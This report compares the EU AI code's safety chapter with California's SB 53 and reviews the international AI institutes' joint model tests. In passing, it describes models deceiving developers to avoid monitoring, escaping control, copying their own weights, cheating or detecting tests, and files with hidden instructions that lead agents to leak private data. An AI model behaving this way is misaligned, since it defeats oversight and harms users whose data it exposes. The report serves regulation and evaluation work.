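An official who wants to compare two AI codes line by line can work through six steps:

1. Compare whom and what each code covers, and how each defines its terms.
2. Match the provisions in a crosswalk.
3. Grade each match as full, partial or absent, in both directions.
4. Compare the proof that each code demands.
5. Choose the legal link between the codes.
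6. Decide who updates the match when either code changes.

Europe and California are a good pair to practise on because several frontier developers have to comply with the rules of both. California isn't a country, but the United States has no federal law on frontier models to use instead. For Europe, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models.

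The chapter is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A company that declined, such as Meta, has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. California's law, SB 53, is compulsory and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

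### Scope and definitions

Both texts apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The EU chapter's threshold is generally 10²⁵ operations, though the AI Office can exempt a model above it or include one below it. SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

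Suppose a start-up with revenue of $100 million trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. In the EU it must assess and reduce the model's risks, whether or not it signs the chapter. In California it must publish basic facts about the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a safety framework. If it had used 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU's rules would still apply but SB 53 wouldn't.

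SB 53 requires more reporting than the EU chapter on models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months. Developers who follow the EU chapter also have to assess risks during development, but they have to send the AI Office a report on a model only when they put it on the market.

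The comparison should also include compliance dates. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the EU's rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. An official who ignored this deadline would overstate what the EU currently requires for older models.

The definition of AI causes little trouble here, because California's wording closely resembles the OECD definition that the EU also used. Trade agreements wouldn't have helped to supply a shared definition. In *AI-Related Disciplines*, Li and Tanita (2024) reviewed five agreements with AI provisions and found that none concretely defined AI.

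The definitions of risk differ much more. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The EU's definition of "systemic risk" sets no numerical threshold and includes serious effects on public health, safety or fundamental rights. If a model defrauded a million people of $500 each, the $500 million loss would be only half of California's threshold, but the EU could still treat the risk as systemic.

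### Matching and grading the provisions

For each provision, the official asks what a developer that already complies with one text would still have to do to comply with the other. The match is full if the developer has to do nothing more, partial if it has to add something, and absent if it has to start from scratch.

The table below grades eight provisions for a large developer whose model is above both thresholds. The grades are one reading of the two texts, and neither government has endorsed them.

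| Provision | Follows the EU chapter: what is left to do in California? | Follows SB 53: what is left to do in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Risks assessed | Partial: add crimes that a model commits on its own, such as theft | Partial: add harmful manipulation and cyberattacks that people direct |
| Capability thresholds | Full | Partial: make them measurable and add a safety margin |
| Safety framework | Partial: publish it and cover California's ten topics | Partial: add detail, including forecasts of new capabilities, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy |
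| Model report | Partial: publish basic facts and summaries | Partial: add full test results and a justification of the remaining risk |
| Incident reports | Partial: add some incidents and a 24-hour deadline | Partial: report more kinds of harm, often sooner |
| Outside evaluation | Full | Absent: find and support qualified evaluators |
| Security of model weights | Full | Partial: meet a minimum level of protection |
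| Internal use | Partial: send summaries every three months | No separate EU duty |

**Risks and thresholds.** Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The EU chapter also covers models that make human attackers more dangerous. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through a cyberattack on a hospital, the risk would fall under the EU chapter but probably not under SB 53.

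A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must take further precautions. Developers who follow the EU chapter must set measurable thresholds, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must leave a margin for error, for instance in case tests underestimate the model, and can proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it sets its thresholds and how it reviews risks before release. Under both, the company chooses the level, so two developers could comply and still disagree about how much hacking ability is too much.

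Developers send the EU's model report to the AI Office with only the redactions that national-security laws require. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable. California's transparency report is public and much shorter. It contains facts such as the release date and intended uses, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. Developers can include the information California requires in a longer document, such as the model card that many companies already publish.

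**Incidents.** The two sets of deadlines are hard to compare in the abstract because they apply to different events. Four invented incidents make the differences clearer:

| Incident | EU chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report required |
| A hacker uses a model to disable a power station permanently, but nobody is hurt | 2 days | No report required |
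| A model escapes human control and causes one death | 10 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are still in imminent danger |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, but causes no harm | No fixed deadline | 15 days, if catastrophic risk has clearly increased |

A developer that adopted the EU's deadlines would therefore miss some of California's, even though the EU's are usually shorter. The deadlines also run from different points, in the EU from when the developer learns that its model was involved and in California from when it discovers the incident.

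**Outside evaluation.** A developer that follows the EU chapter must have independent experts evaluate a new model, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and disclose how much they were involved, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

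**Weight security.** The EU chapter requires developers to protect model weights from a team of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no inside access. Developers must also guard against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself. The chapter lists specific measures, such as strong encryption, but developers can use others that achieve the same objective. California requires large developers to publish a description of their security practices and then follow them, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for those practices.

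### Why the direction matters

Suppose country A's code has 20 duties and country B's has eight, and seven appear in both. A developer that follows A's code meets seven of B's eight duties (88 percent), but one that follows B's code meets only seven of A's 20 (35 percent). Japan and Singapore found a similar difference when they compared their cybersecurity labels, and a single figure for overlap would not have shown it.

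In the EU–California table, a developer that follows the EU chapter has three full matches, while one that follows SB 53 has none. After complying in Europe, a developer mostly has to publish documents, send summaries and add a few types of incident. After complying in California, it may still have to recruit outside evaluators and protect its weights against professional thieves, which could take months. The table gives the same "partial" grade to the safety framework in one direction and weight security in the other, though publishing a framework is far less work than stopping professional thieves. A crosswalk therefore needs a note beside each grade describing the remaining work.

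### What each side accepts as proof

California relies heavily on public disclosure. Anyone can read a large developer's framework and transparency reports, although the company can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why. Employees who manage critical safety risks can report violations to the state's Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation.

The EU relies more on the regulator. The AI Office receives unredacted documents and any available reports from outside evaluators, and it can ask for more test samples. The public gets summaries only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

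Officials in California can't check an EU model report unless somebody gives it to them. European officials can read a Californian transparency report but not necessarily the evidence behind it. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but foreign governments aren't on that list. Before either side could rely on the other's supervision, the two would need a way to share confidential reports.

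Similar terms can also describe different kinds of evidence. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. As METR explains, the auditor will check whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. The EU's outside evaluation tests the model itself, so the two requirements don't match.

### Choosing the legal link

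A crosswalk has no legal effect by itself. Even with eight full matches between two codes, a developer would still have to comply with each code separately until a government decided otherwise. Governments can connect the codes in four main ways.

One jurisdiction can match another's AI rules by copying the text. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, but both cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and Illinois also added audits. Copying produces close matches at first, but each legislature can then amend its version separately.

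**Citing a shared standard.** A government can refer to a standard in its law or guidance instead of writing out every requirement. In their chapter, Samwald and colleagues recognise that developers may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the chapter's provisions. The chapter contains no similar provision for foreign laws.

**Treating compliance abroad as compliance at home.** This is equivalence, and SB 53 has a narrow version of it. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It works like this:

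1. The developer tells the office that it will follow the designated federal document.
2. California then treats it as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules, as long as it meets the federal requirements.
3. If it doesn't meet them, it breaks California's law too.
4. If the federal document no longer qualifies, the office must withdraw the designation.

A guidance document can qualify, so California could make voluntary federal advice enforceable against a developer that chose to follow it. But the clause covers only incident reports, so a federal rule can't replace the safety framework or the transparency report. The clause doesn't cover foreign rules, and following the EU chapter gives a developer no legal credit in California.

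California can't sign a treaty with the EU, but its legislature could extend the clause to European rules. That would save developers less work than readers might expect from the table, because they would still have to publish most of what California wants made public. In the other direction, a developer could offer its SB 53 documents to the European Commission as an alternative way to comply with the AI Act. The Commission would have to judge whether they were adequate, and the lack of an outside evaluation would be an obvious problem.

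The EU and Canada have said they want to accept each other's AI safety assessments (mutual recognition). A crosswalk can show them how similar their codes are, but not whether they can trust each other's testers.

### How a British code became a European standard

Britain has taken the shared-standard approach with its AI security rules. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) aims to protect AI systems from attacks, such as corrupting a model's training data. It applies to businesses of any size that build or deploy AI, while the European Commission says the EU chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers.

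The British text became a European standard in just over ten months:

- In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines on secure AI development, which 19 international partners endorsed.
- From May to August 2024, the government consulted on a draft code. Eighty percent of respondents supported the plan. Afterwards the UK government added a principle on what to do when a company retires a model or transfers it to somebody else.
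- On 31 January 2025, it published the final voluntary code, with 13 principles, and said it would submit the text to ETSI, a European standards body.
- In April 2025, ETSI published a technical specification based on the code.
- From September to December 2025, national standards bodies considered the text and voted on it. ETSI adopted it as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December.

The UK government prepared for its code to become a European standard by using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as standards bodies do. Hall, a British official, explains in the post *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that the British Standards Institution represented the UK in the European process. Britain could therefore turn its code into a European standard from outside the EU.

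Officials barely need a crosswalk to compare the two texts, because ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has the same 13 principles as the code, and most provisions are identical. ETSI even left a reference to "the voluntary Code" in its definition of end-users. ETSI also added notes linking the code's terms to European law. For instance, a "developer" can be a "provider" under the AI Act, and a "system operator" can be a "deployer".

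The match with the EU's chapter for frontier models is much weaker. Under the standard, developers must put "proportionate protections" in place where model weights could be confidential. A developer could reasonably decide that protections can be proportionate without being strong enough to stop ten professionals with €1 million. The standard recommends independent security testers but doesn't require them.

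National standards bodies in ETSI's system had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Serbia, which is also outside the EU, adopted it unchanged on 31 March, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *SRPS ETSI EN 304 223 V2.1.1:2026* (2026). Companies can now cite the same standard in contracts with suppliers in several countries, which Hall says is one of the standard's main uses.

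Adopting the text as a national standard doesn't make it compulsory. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act only if the EU formally lists the standard for that purpose. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the entry for the text from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists no linked directive or regulation.

ETSI wants countries everywhere to use the standard. It has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries (ETSI, 2026), but European national bodies formally approved the standard. In a trade dispute, another government might therefore argue that the standard isn't international under WTO rules. If that argument succeeded, a country outside Europe that had copied the standard into its law would lose the legal protection that international standards provide.

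### Official crosswalks and a shared vocabulary

The best-known official crosswalks are based on the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's media and technology regulator matched the framework to AI Verify, Singapore's system for testing AI. In 2024, American and Japanese officials matched it to Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. They started with terminology in April and published a comparison of the contents in September.

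The documents are organised differently, so the crosswalks are useful as an index. NIST groups a company's tasks under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. AI Verify is organised by principles such as transparency and fairness. A company that has completed Singapore's checks can use the crosswalk to find the parts of the American framework it already has evidence for.

All of these documents are voluntary, so the crosswalks don't exempt a company from any legal duty. No regulator appears to accept one as proof of compliance, and there seem to be no good figures on how many companies use them.

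Standards bodies have used this kind of work more visibly. ETSI reports in *A world first* (2026) that it has matched its security standard to NIST's AI Cyber Profile, Singapore's AI security guidelines and the EU's AI Act. ETSI (2025) had earlier compared the Act with its own work plan to look for gaps. A standards body can use such a comparison to decide what to write next without a regulator's approval.

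Private organisations have published comparisons where governments haven't. The law firm Freshfields has compared SB 53 with the EU's AI Act, and METR has compared the EU chapter with the laws of three American states. These comparisons help companies plan, but a developer can't defend itself by citing one.

The EU and the United States also published a shared list of 65 AI terms through their Trade and Technology Council in May 2023, followed by a second edition in April 2024. The list can help officials notice when they are using the same word for different things, but it doesn't change either side's law. The EU chapter gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, and SB 53 has its own, so a court deciding what "loss of control" meant would start with those texts.

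Trade agreements could give crosswalks a firmer basis. Of the five agreements that Li and Tanita studied, only the one between Britain and Singapore explicitly mentions making AI governance frameworks work together. The two governments could use that agreement to publish a joint crosswalk and commit to maintaining it.

### Who keeps the match up to date

A crosswalk compares two texts as they stand on a particular day, so it may need checking when either one changes. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act on 8 July 2026, so anyone who had matched another country's rules to the Act in June had to check them again. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It must consider the thresholds in international standards,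 but only the legislature can change the law.

Governments that cite a standard have to decide whether later versions apply automatically. ETSI distinguishes between references to a specific version and references to a document in general, which always mean the latest version. A law that cited "EN 304 223 V2.1.1" would stay the same when ETSI revised the standard. A law that cited only "EN 304 223" could follow each revision without a vote in parliament, but ETSI's members would in effect be changing national law.

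Even Britain has been slow to update its code to match the standard it started. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the official page for the code, says the government will update the code to mirror ETSI's version. In its news item *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), the trade association techUK said it expected this to happen soon. By May 2026 the page listed no update. The delay does little harm while the two texts are almost identical, but it would matter after a major revision.

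Some duties change without any edit to the text. The EU chapter exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download. When a company releases a powerful open model, the chapter may no longer require other developers to protect the weights of weaker ones. A crosswalk that marked weight security as "partial" would then be wrong for those models.

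Two governments could handle this with a short agreement. Each would name the office responsible for the crosswalk, tell the other about any amendment within, say, 30 days, and regrade only the affected provisions. Each match would expire after two years unless both offices renewed it.

Developers would also need time to adjust if a match failed, and the EU chapter offers a precedent. Under the chapter, a developer can treat a model as safe because it resembles an older one. If the older model loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped.

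### Where a good match can mislead

Both the EU and California expect each developer to follow its own safety framework. In California, a large developer that doesn't can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's limit is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, so a company with turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. Ignoring the exchange rate, California's Attorney General would have to prove about 300 violations to reach the same total.

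California penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a developer there can also reduce its legal risk by promising less. The EU chapter makes that harder by requiring frameworks to be state of the art. Two countries could therefore word the duty to follow a framework identically and still get very different frameworks from the same company.

**Ageing thresholds.** As algorithms improve, a capable model can fall below one code's threshold before the other's. If a model that once took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train came to need only 2 × 10²⁵, it would still be above the EU's threshold but no longer above California's, and the Californian rules in the table would no longer apply to it. Officials should periodically check which models are above both thresholds, even when neither law has changed.

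**Alignment downward.** Officials who want a quick agreement may be tempted to keep only what two codes have in common. For stolen weights, a joint code based on what the EU chapter and SB 53 share would require a report only if somebody died or was injured, and would allow the slower deadline of 15 days. A joint code built from the stricter rules would require a report on any serious theft within five days. A developer that sells in both places already has to meet the stricter rule, so the weaker joint code would reduce safety.

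One side may also weaken its text while officials are still comparing the two. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). If another government had agreed to recognise the bill based on the earlier draft, it would have accepted a weaker law than the one it had reviewed.

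Governments can avoid much of this by recognising individual provisions instead of whole codes. For example, the EU could accept the risk summaries in a Californian transparency report as part of its own model report, and still require outside evaluation and a minimum level of security, which California does not require. This would spare developers some duplicated writing.

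## What the institutes' joint tests have shown

Before one government can rely on another's evaluation of an AI model, it needs to know whether its own tests would give the same score. Institutes in the Network have tested models together since late 2024. At first they often got different scores for the same model, though they could usually find out why.

### The Network and its change of name

The Network grew out of a statement governments released at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. It launched in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to work on research, testing, guidance (including shared ways of interpreting tests) and the inclusion of countries at all levels of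 development. Most of these plans included the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so they committed members to little. The launch also brought more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*.

Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, reported early concern about the future of the US institute and about Britain's apparent reluctance to make developers hand over models for testing.

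In December 2025 the Network's members met in San Diego, removed "safety" from its name and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and argues that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, an article from the digital-policy project CADE, describes a move towards rigorous and comparable methods. The American aims are more political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says US participation is meant to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

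Critics of the new name can argue that the network's mission has narrowed. In 2024 the members planned to work together on interpreting tests, but *Best Practice* (2026), the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, leaves interpretation out. But the joint tests had focused on method from the start, so the new name partly describes work the members were already doing. Governments that disagree about regulation may also find it easier to cooperate on measurement.

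The members ran three joint exercises between October 2024 and July 2025, the last of them in two parts:

| | Pilot | Languages | Agents: leaks and fraud | Agents: cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First results | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Lead institutes | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore | UK |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two, unnamed | Two open models, unnamed |
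| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 per language | 119 |
| Languages | English, plus one benchmark in 14 languages | 10 | 9 | Not a variable |
| Runs | Not reported | One | One | Ten attempts per task |

The United States took part only in the pilot, although the cyber tests used software from its institute.

### One model, three institutes

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores on school maths problems and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions:

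| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Maths, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading (F1 score, which combines precision and recall) | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

All three institutes had asked the model to write out its reasoning on the maths problems, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same worked examples. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to the code that extracted the final answer. A program that cuts a solution off early or looks for the answer in the wrong place can mark a correct solution wrong. Singapore first scored the model as getting 10.1 percent of the problems wrong, but the corrected figure was 3.8 percent.

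The reading scores had no such error. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions. The British and Singaporean teams gave only basic instructions, though Singapore added four worked examples. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one because the American team had in effect measured what the model can do with expert prompting, while the British team had measured what it does with a plain request.

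The American institute also ran a benchmark in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had supplied reasoning examples only in English, so the members decided they needed native speakers.

### Translation and automated graders

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues report it in full in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts tested whether two open models would help with violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of privacy or theft of intellectual property, and whether users could trick them into ignoring their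 safeguards. Both people and a third AI model graded the responses.

Human graders judged an average of 85.1 percent of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, especially against attempts to trick the models. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of these attempts. Privacy safeguards were an exception, and were weaker in English than in several other languages.

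The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 percent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin, but on less than 5 percent in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreements were over responses in which a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. One user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needed and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automated grader accepted the response because of the warning, while the human grader rejected it because the details would help the user go ahead. A foreign report that used this grader would be much less reliable about Japanese than about some other languages, even with identical software and settings.

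Human graders weren't perfectly consistent either, and sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. But Vij and colleagues found that over 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the models' responses.

National law affected the grades too. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Eliot's work had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The same response could be unacceptable in a country with a longer copyright term, so institutes that share a prompt, a model and a grading method may still need different standards for an acceptable answer.

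### Testing agents

In July 2025 the Network published results from tests of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The results accompanied a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Britain, Singapore and Japan as the leaders of the tests.

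Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe both parts in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. In the part on leaks and fraud, Singapore ran two models through simulated tasks in nine languages. Some users openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. Others made an ordinary request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send out private data. A third group made ordinary requests with a hidden risk, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

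One model behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks on average and the other in about 23 percent. These rates were lower than in the language exercise, but the models and tasks differed. Automated grading was also harder. Depending on the language, one automated grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. In one case, both graders classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

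A single pass rate could also mislead. An agent passed by refusing a harmful request but failed by refusing a harmless one, so France's institute recommended a separate rate for each type of task. Canada's institute found that the agents often started harmful tasks in Farsi but failed to finish them. They couldn't operate the translated tools, so they looked safer in Farsi than in English in some tests. The Canadian testers expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

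The cyber tests varied one setting at a time. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models, labelled E and F, puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden string of text, for instance by breaking a code. There were 79 puzzles in a set called Intercode and 40 harder ones in a set called Cybench. The choice of puzzles mattered most. In one set of runs, E solved about 68 percent of Intercode and 11 percent of Cybench, and F about 57 and 8 percent. Other changes had these effects:

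| Change | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness of output) raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | E's average on Intercode fell by about 39 percent; F changed little |
| Limit on text doubled from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) | Almost none |
| Different instructions | No significant effect |
| One tool removed | No significant effect, but the agents used far more tokens |

Seah and colleagues name F as the model sensitive to temperature in their closing summary, but the statistical results point to E. In a separate check on leaks and fraud, South Korea's institute tried 11 temperatures on another model and found no significant difference. Testers therefore can't assume that a setting that was harmless for one model will be so for the next.

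The result on token limits may not apply to stronger models either. The 2026 guidance refers evaluators to British work on cyber tasks, where higher token limits did raise success rates.

Testers' mistakes caused some of the failures. One puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which made four of ten attempts fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 percent of E's failed attempts and 40 percent of F's. The agents could still have solved many of these puzzles another way, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they were, which is more dangerous for a regulator than overestimating them.

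Singapore and South Korea followed up with their own test of agents in routine office work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can finish ordinary tasks without leaking sensitive data. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) chose this question because agents can expose data even when nobody is attacking them, for example by failing to notice that a document is confidential.

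### How the number of attempts changes a score

Suppose institutes A and B give the same model the same 100 hacking tasks. The model always solves 20 of them, never solves another 40, and has a 20 percent chance of solving each of the remaining 40 on any attempt.

Institute A allows one attempt at each task. The model should solve the 20 easy tasks and 8 of the uncertain ones (40 × 0.2), for a score of 28 percent. Institute B allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance of failing an uncertain task ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so the model should solve about 36 of those 40 tasks.

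| Tasks | A: one attempt | B: any success in ten | Average over ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 uncertain | 8 | 36 | 8 |
| 40 impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 28% | 56% | 28% |

If both countries blocked models that scored above 50 percent, B's government would block this one and A's would allow it, even though neither institute made a mistake. B's method suits a risk where an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. An average is more useful to a company that wants to know how often a model will do a job correctly.

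Uncertain tasks are common. Seah and colleagues found that E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and F did the same on 45. Extra attempts made the average steadier, though those after the fifth helped little.

If B publishes the result of every attempt rather than only "56 percent", A can calculate the score by its own method without repeating the test.

### The guidance of July 2026

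In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, including the need for clear objectives, repeatable methods and attention to different languages. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them along with questions the members hadn't settled, such as how much information to share. The members had completed their first full guidance by the time they met in Seoul in July. The guidance is for outside evaluators who test models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

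Under the guidance, evaluators first write down why they are testing, which ability they want to measure and why the chosen test measures it. They should check that the test is not so easy or so hard that it can't distinguish between the models.

Evaluators should always grade models in the same way so that results are comparable, but they don't always have to use the same prompts. Instructions that suit one model may hold another back, so a test of the most a model can do should give each model instructions that work well for it. The American team's work on its reading prompts was therefore reasonable for measuring the model's best performance, but its score wasn't directly comparable with the British one.

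Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability by trying different instructions and settings. The main danger is that evaluators tune these to the same questions they use for the final score, which can inflate it. The guidance therefore recommends three separate sets of questions. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 5 to explore how the model behaves, 145 to improve the instructions and 50 for the final score.

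Evaluators should start with small trial runs and then keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs. They should also record the model version, hosting company, code and all settings. The host matters because the same model can have different abilities on different hosts, for instance if one company compresses it to save money. Evaluators should read some of the logs for signs of cheating, such as looking up answers online, and for signs that the model detected that it was being tested.

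These rules would have helped the pilot teams find their differences sooner. But the guidance mostly requires evaluators to record and justify their choices, and it doesn't set a number of attempts. Institutes A and B could both follow it and still report 28 and 56 percent, although readers could then see why the results differed.

The guidance also covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, though these are often the most relevant to serious risks. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

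### Whole systems, secrets and small budgets

Several members published papers on the questions left open in February. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers testing the product people use, rather than only the model inside it, and recommends realistic tools, users and data. A model might invent a historical fact, but a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay the refund. Realistic testing makes a result more useful to the company that runs the product but harder to compare with results from elsewhere, a problem the institute leaves open.

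*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, favours openness by default, with evaluators reporting their purpose, methods, settings, conflicts of interest and margins of error. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for example, the 95 percent range runs from 74 to 89, so another model that gets 87 may not be better. In the agent tests, one model passed 57 percent of its 156 tasks in English and 47 percent in Farsi. The same calculation would give ranges of roughly 49 to 65 and 40 to 55, so even a ten-point gap could be partly chance.

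Canada's institute would still withhold test questions about weapons or cyberattacks, methods for defeating safeguards, and enough of each test to prevent developers from training models on it. Trusted governments could see more than the public. The pilot teams found their error only because they could read each other's code and logs, so institutes will need secure ways to read each other's code and logs when these contain dangerous material. Otherwise, they will find it hardest to check each other's work on the risks that matter most across borders.

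France's paper is about testing with limited resources. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators should first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. They can then run a test that needs few resources and continue only if it finds something. A small institute could use this approach to decide which foreign results are worth repeating.

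### From joint tests to international standards

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, proposed three groups through which institutes could help write standards, and rated each one:

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the Seoul Declaration, mostly US allies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
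| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (explaining how models work) |

The proposals can be combined. For example, a small group could draft a standard quickly and then submit it to ISO and IEC, where institutes would mainly advise their countries' official delegations. Fort notes that ISO and IEC typically revise their standards only every five years and charge for most of them.

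The Network's work since then is closest to the first proposal, although its members aren't exactly the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration. Germany and Italy signed but aren't members, and Kenya is a member that didn't sign. The July guidance builds mostly on a national draft, from NIST, much as a European standard grew out of Britain's AI security code. But the guidance is only advisory, and Fort pointed out that most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff to act as standards bodies.

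The Network is an unlikely place for the second proposal because China isn't a member and the United States participates partly to counter "authoritarian influence".

For the third, the Network would have to submit its guidance to a body such as ISO. Submitting it would strengthen the guidance's position under the WTO's rules on international standards. The British announcement in July called for coordination with standards bodies but didn't mention any plan to submit the text.

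### Why regulators can't yet rely on the results

None of the joint exercises shows that a government would accept another's result in a regulatory decision. The institutes tested models to improve their methods, and no regulator had to decide whether to allow or block a model. Seah and colleagues say that test results and model capabilities were not their main focus. Australia's AI Safety Institute says its role is to give regulators technical information and support.

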